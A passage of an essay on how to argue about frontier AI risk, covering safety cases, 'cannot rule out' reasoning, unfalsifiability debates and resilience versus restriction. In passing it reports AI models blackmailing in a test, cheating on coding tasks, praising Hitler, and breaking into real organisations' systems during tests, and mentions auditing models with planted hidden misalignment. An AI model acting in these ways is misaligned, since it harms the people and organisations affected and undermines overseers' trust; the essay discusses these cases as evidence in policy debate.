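*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes moving the burden to AI developers in stages. They would first have to notify the government of a large training run, then submit a risk assessment or safety case before starting it, and perhaps eventually wait for approval, as companies do before launching a rocket. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, wants developers to borrow more of the methods that aerospace, nuclear and car engineers use in their safety cases.

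Several features of language models make this difficult. A medicine has a stated use, but the same model may write advertisements, control a computer and answer questions about viruses. Engineers can calculate how often an aircraft's parts will fail, but the science of evaluating frontier models is "nascent", according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 within about ten weeks in the autumn of 2026, whereas the dioxin study alone took two years. A regulator can have a drug taken off the shelves but can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

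Responsibility is also hard to assign because customers build models into their own systems. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that DeepMind's argument about Gemini applied only to use inside Google, under Google's own oversight. A bank that buys access to Gemini does not get that oversight and has to work out its own controls. In car and railway engineering, the supplier of a part states the conditions under which it is safe, and the company that uses the part shows that its product meets those conditions. An AI developer could likewise certify a model only for systems in which, say, a person approves every payment, and the bank would have to show that its system works that way.

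### "Nobody can rule it out"

Critics of AI safety arguments have a strong complaint that the phrase "cannot rule out" applies to almost anything. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) gives the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Nobody there can prove that the cookies aren't part of a plot to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of a plot, they should eat them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who work at the AI company Mechanize, apply the same reasoning to the idea that today's friendly models secretly want to kill us.

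Calculating expected harm can make the problem worse. If a harm is large enough, even a tiny probability of it justifies any precaution, and people can always imagine a larger harm. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises Pascal an astronomical reward in exchange for his wallet. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but however low he sets the probability that the promise is true, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to outweigh it.

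In *AI as Normal Technology*, an influential essay, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the calculation itself. They argue that estimating a probability requires either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are based on neither, and often differ by orders of magnitude. Nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost to a restriction, or even be sure that it would reduce the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

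They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled which.

These are good objections to treating a bare possibility as evidence, but they don't apply equally to every danger. People eat a coworker's cookies because they know of countless shared cookies and almost no poisonings. New models with new abilities have no comparable record, and some dangers are supported by specific evidence. Models have broken into real organisations, which makes a harmful AI cyberattack a much more ordinary prediction than a secret plan to kill everyone. The asteroid also shows how to respond to a speculative risk. Astronomers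 took more measurements even though the true figure might have been zero rather than 2%, because measuring took little effort compared with the harm an impact could do.

Taking small probabilities seriously doesn't have to lead to Pascal's mugging, either. Homeowners insure against fires that will probably never happen, and aircraft engineers design against failures they expect less than once in a billion hours. These precautions are sensible because people know how fires start and how parts fail, whereas the mugger offers only a larger promise. If someone can defend a precaution only by making the imagined harm bigger, it is probably a bad precaution.

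A company that releases a model without a precaution is acting as if the probability of harm were below the precaution's break-even point, even if it refuses to estimate that probability. When estimates disagree, it is better to look for precautions that make sense across most of them. If experts' estimates run from 0.01% to 10%, a precaution with a break-even probability of 0.005% is worth taking on every estimate, and one with a break-even probability of 20% is worth taking on none. The disagreement matters only for precautions whose break-even probability falls within the experts' range. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly ask policymakers to prefer measures that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

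### Claims that no observation could disprove

Barnett and colleagues mainly criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI trained with anything like current methods will acquire alien aims and, once powerful enough, kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues call this theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no predictions that anyone can test before AI becomes superintelligent. Millions of people use language models every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about a model's aims, because developers trained it to behave that way.

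Yudkowsky and Soares offer six kinds of evidence, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in a test, models that cheat on coding tasks, and a period when the chatbot Grok praised Hitler. They say this is what alien drives would look like. Barnett and colleagues say that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are distinctly human. If both theories can explain the same evidence after the fact, that evidence gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

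An unfalsifiable claim can still be true. If a model could hide its aims perfectly until it was too powerful to stop, no earlier observation would reveal them. But people who hold such a theory should not be very confident in it, since it has never passed a test that it could have failed. The opposite view becomes just as hard to refute if its holders treat every year without a catastrophe as proof of safety and every incident as a fault that developers will soon fix.

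Under probability theory, if seeing something would raise the probability of danger, not seeing it must lower that probability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has harmful aims. In a certain test, it would attempt blackmail 40% of the time if it has such aims and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Seeing blackmail should then raise the probability of harmful aims to 50%, and not seeing it should lower the probability to about 14%. Anyone who would publicise the blackmail as a warning should also be willing to report its absence as mildly good news.

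For most of the dangers that developers test for, it is possible to say in advance what would count against them:

- **Biological weapons:** Novices with access to the model do no better at harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty than novices with only a search engine.
- **Cyberattack:** Skilled attackers with the model, plenty of time and no safeguards repeatedly fail to get into well-defended test networks.
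- **Hidden misalignment:** Auditors find nearly all the harmful tendencies that other researchers have deliberately planted in similar models, and find none in this one.
- **Automated AI research:** Models keep failing at open-ended research while their scores on short tasks rise.

Researchers have begun collecting evidence of the last kind. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that leading AI agents were asked to do open-ended AI research and that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the exercise regularly with better models, so a later round could reverse the result.

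### Resilience instead of restriction

Instead of restricting models, Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm from any source. They argue that developers can't make a model impossible to misuse, because whether a request is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no way to determine whether it is for marketing or phishing. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop a phishing attack regardless of who wrote the message. Similarly, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders whether or not the customer used AI.

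*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that keeping powerful models out of most people's hands is difficult and brittle. It estimates that the abilities of the best models become widely available within months. Enforcing a longer delay would require controls on what people can publish and download. Governments have overreached in this way before. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a US bill would have criminalised putting any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The US government also restricted encryption software, which later made online banking possible, and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Free tools have for years found software flaws far faster than people can, and they have mostly helped defenders.

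Kapoor and Narayanan are open to some precautions, but they ask for a stronger justification the more a measure acts on predicted harms, burdens companies for what other people might do, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They accept that evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare.

Kapoor and Narayanan's case is strongest where a defence works against people and AI alike. Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely managed to design virus fragments that would both pass DNA screening and fit together. Their case is weaker where the defences don't exist yet. They concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that the US government's record on resilience has been "underwhelming". *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that the companies running America's critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks. Two of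 the organisations that Claude models broke into during tests did not notice until Anthropic told them.

The break-ins also weaken an assumption in the 2025 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a system would have to succeed at less important work before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's models gained access to other organisations' systems without either company having decided that its models were ready for it.

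Resilience and restriction can also support each other. A six-month delay prevents much more harm if defenders spend it fixing the flaws that the model has found. If nobody uses the time, the delay prevents little harm, so the break-even probability for delaying the model is high.

### An honest use of "cannot rule out"

Someone who says that a danger cannot be ruled out should name the harm, the mechanism by which the model would cause it, a rough probability, and the evidence that would change their mind. Someone who says only that "nobody can rule out that the next chatbot will turn on us" has named at best a vague harm. OpenAI did much better in its August 2026 statement about Astra, where it named a harm and a mechanism. It then ran tests that could have shown the worry to be mistaken, but they confirmed it. OpenAI gave no probability, so outsiders could not judge whether pausing its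 work was worthwhile.

Someone who says a model is safe enough should meet the same conditions. In finding that Mythos 5.2 cannot replace a leading weapons specialist, Anthropic identified a harm and a mechanism, but the finding doesn't include what Mowshowitz asked for, the test score that would have reversed it. Anthropic could answer him by publishing that score before its next planning exercise begins.
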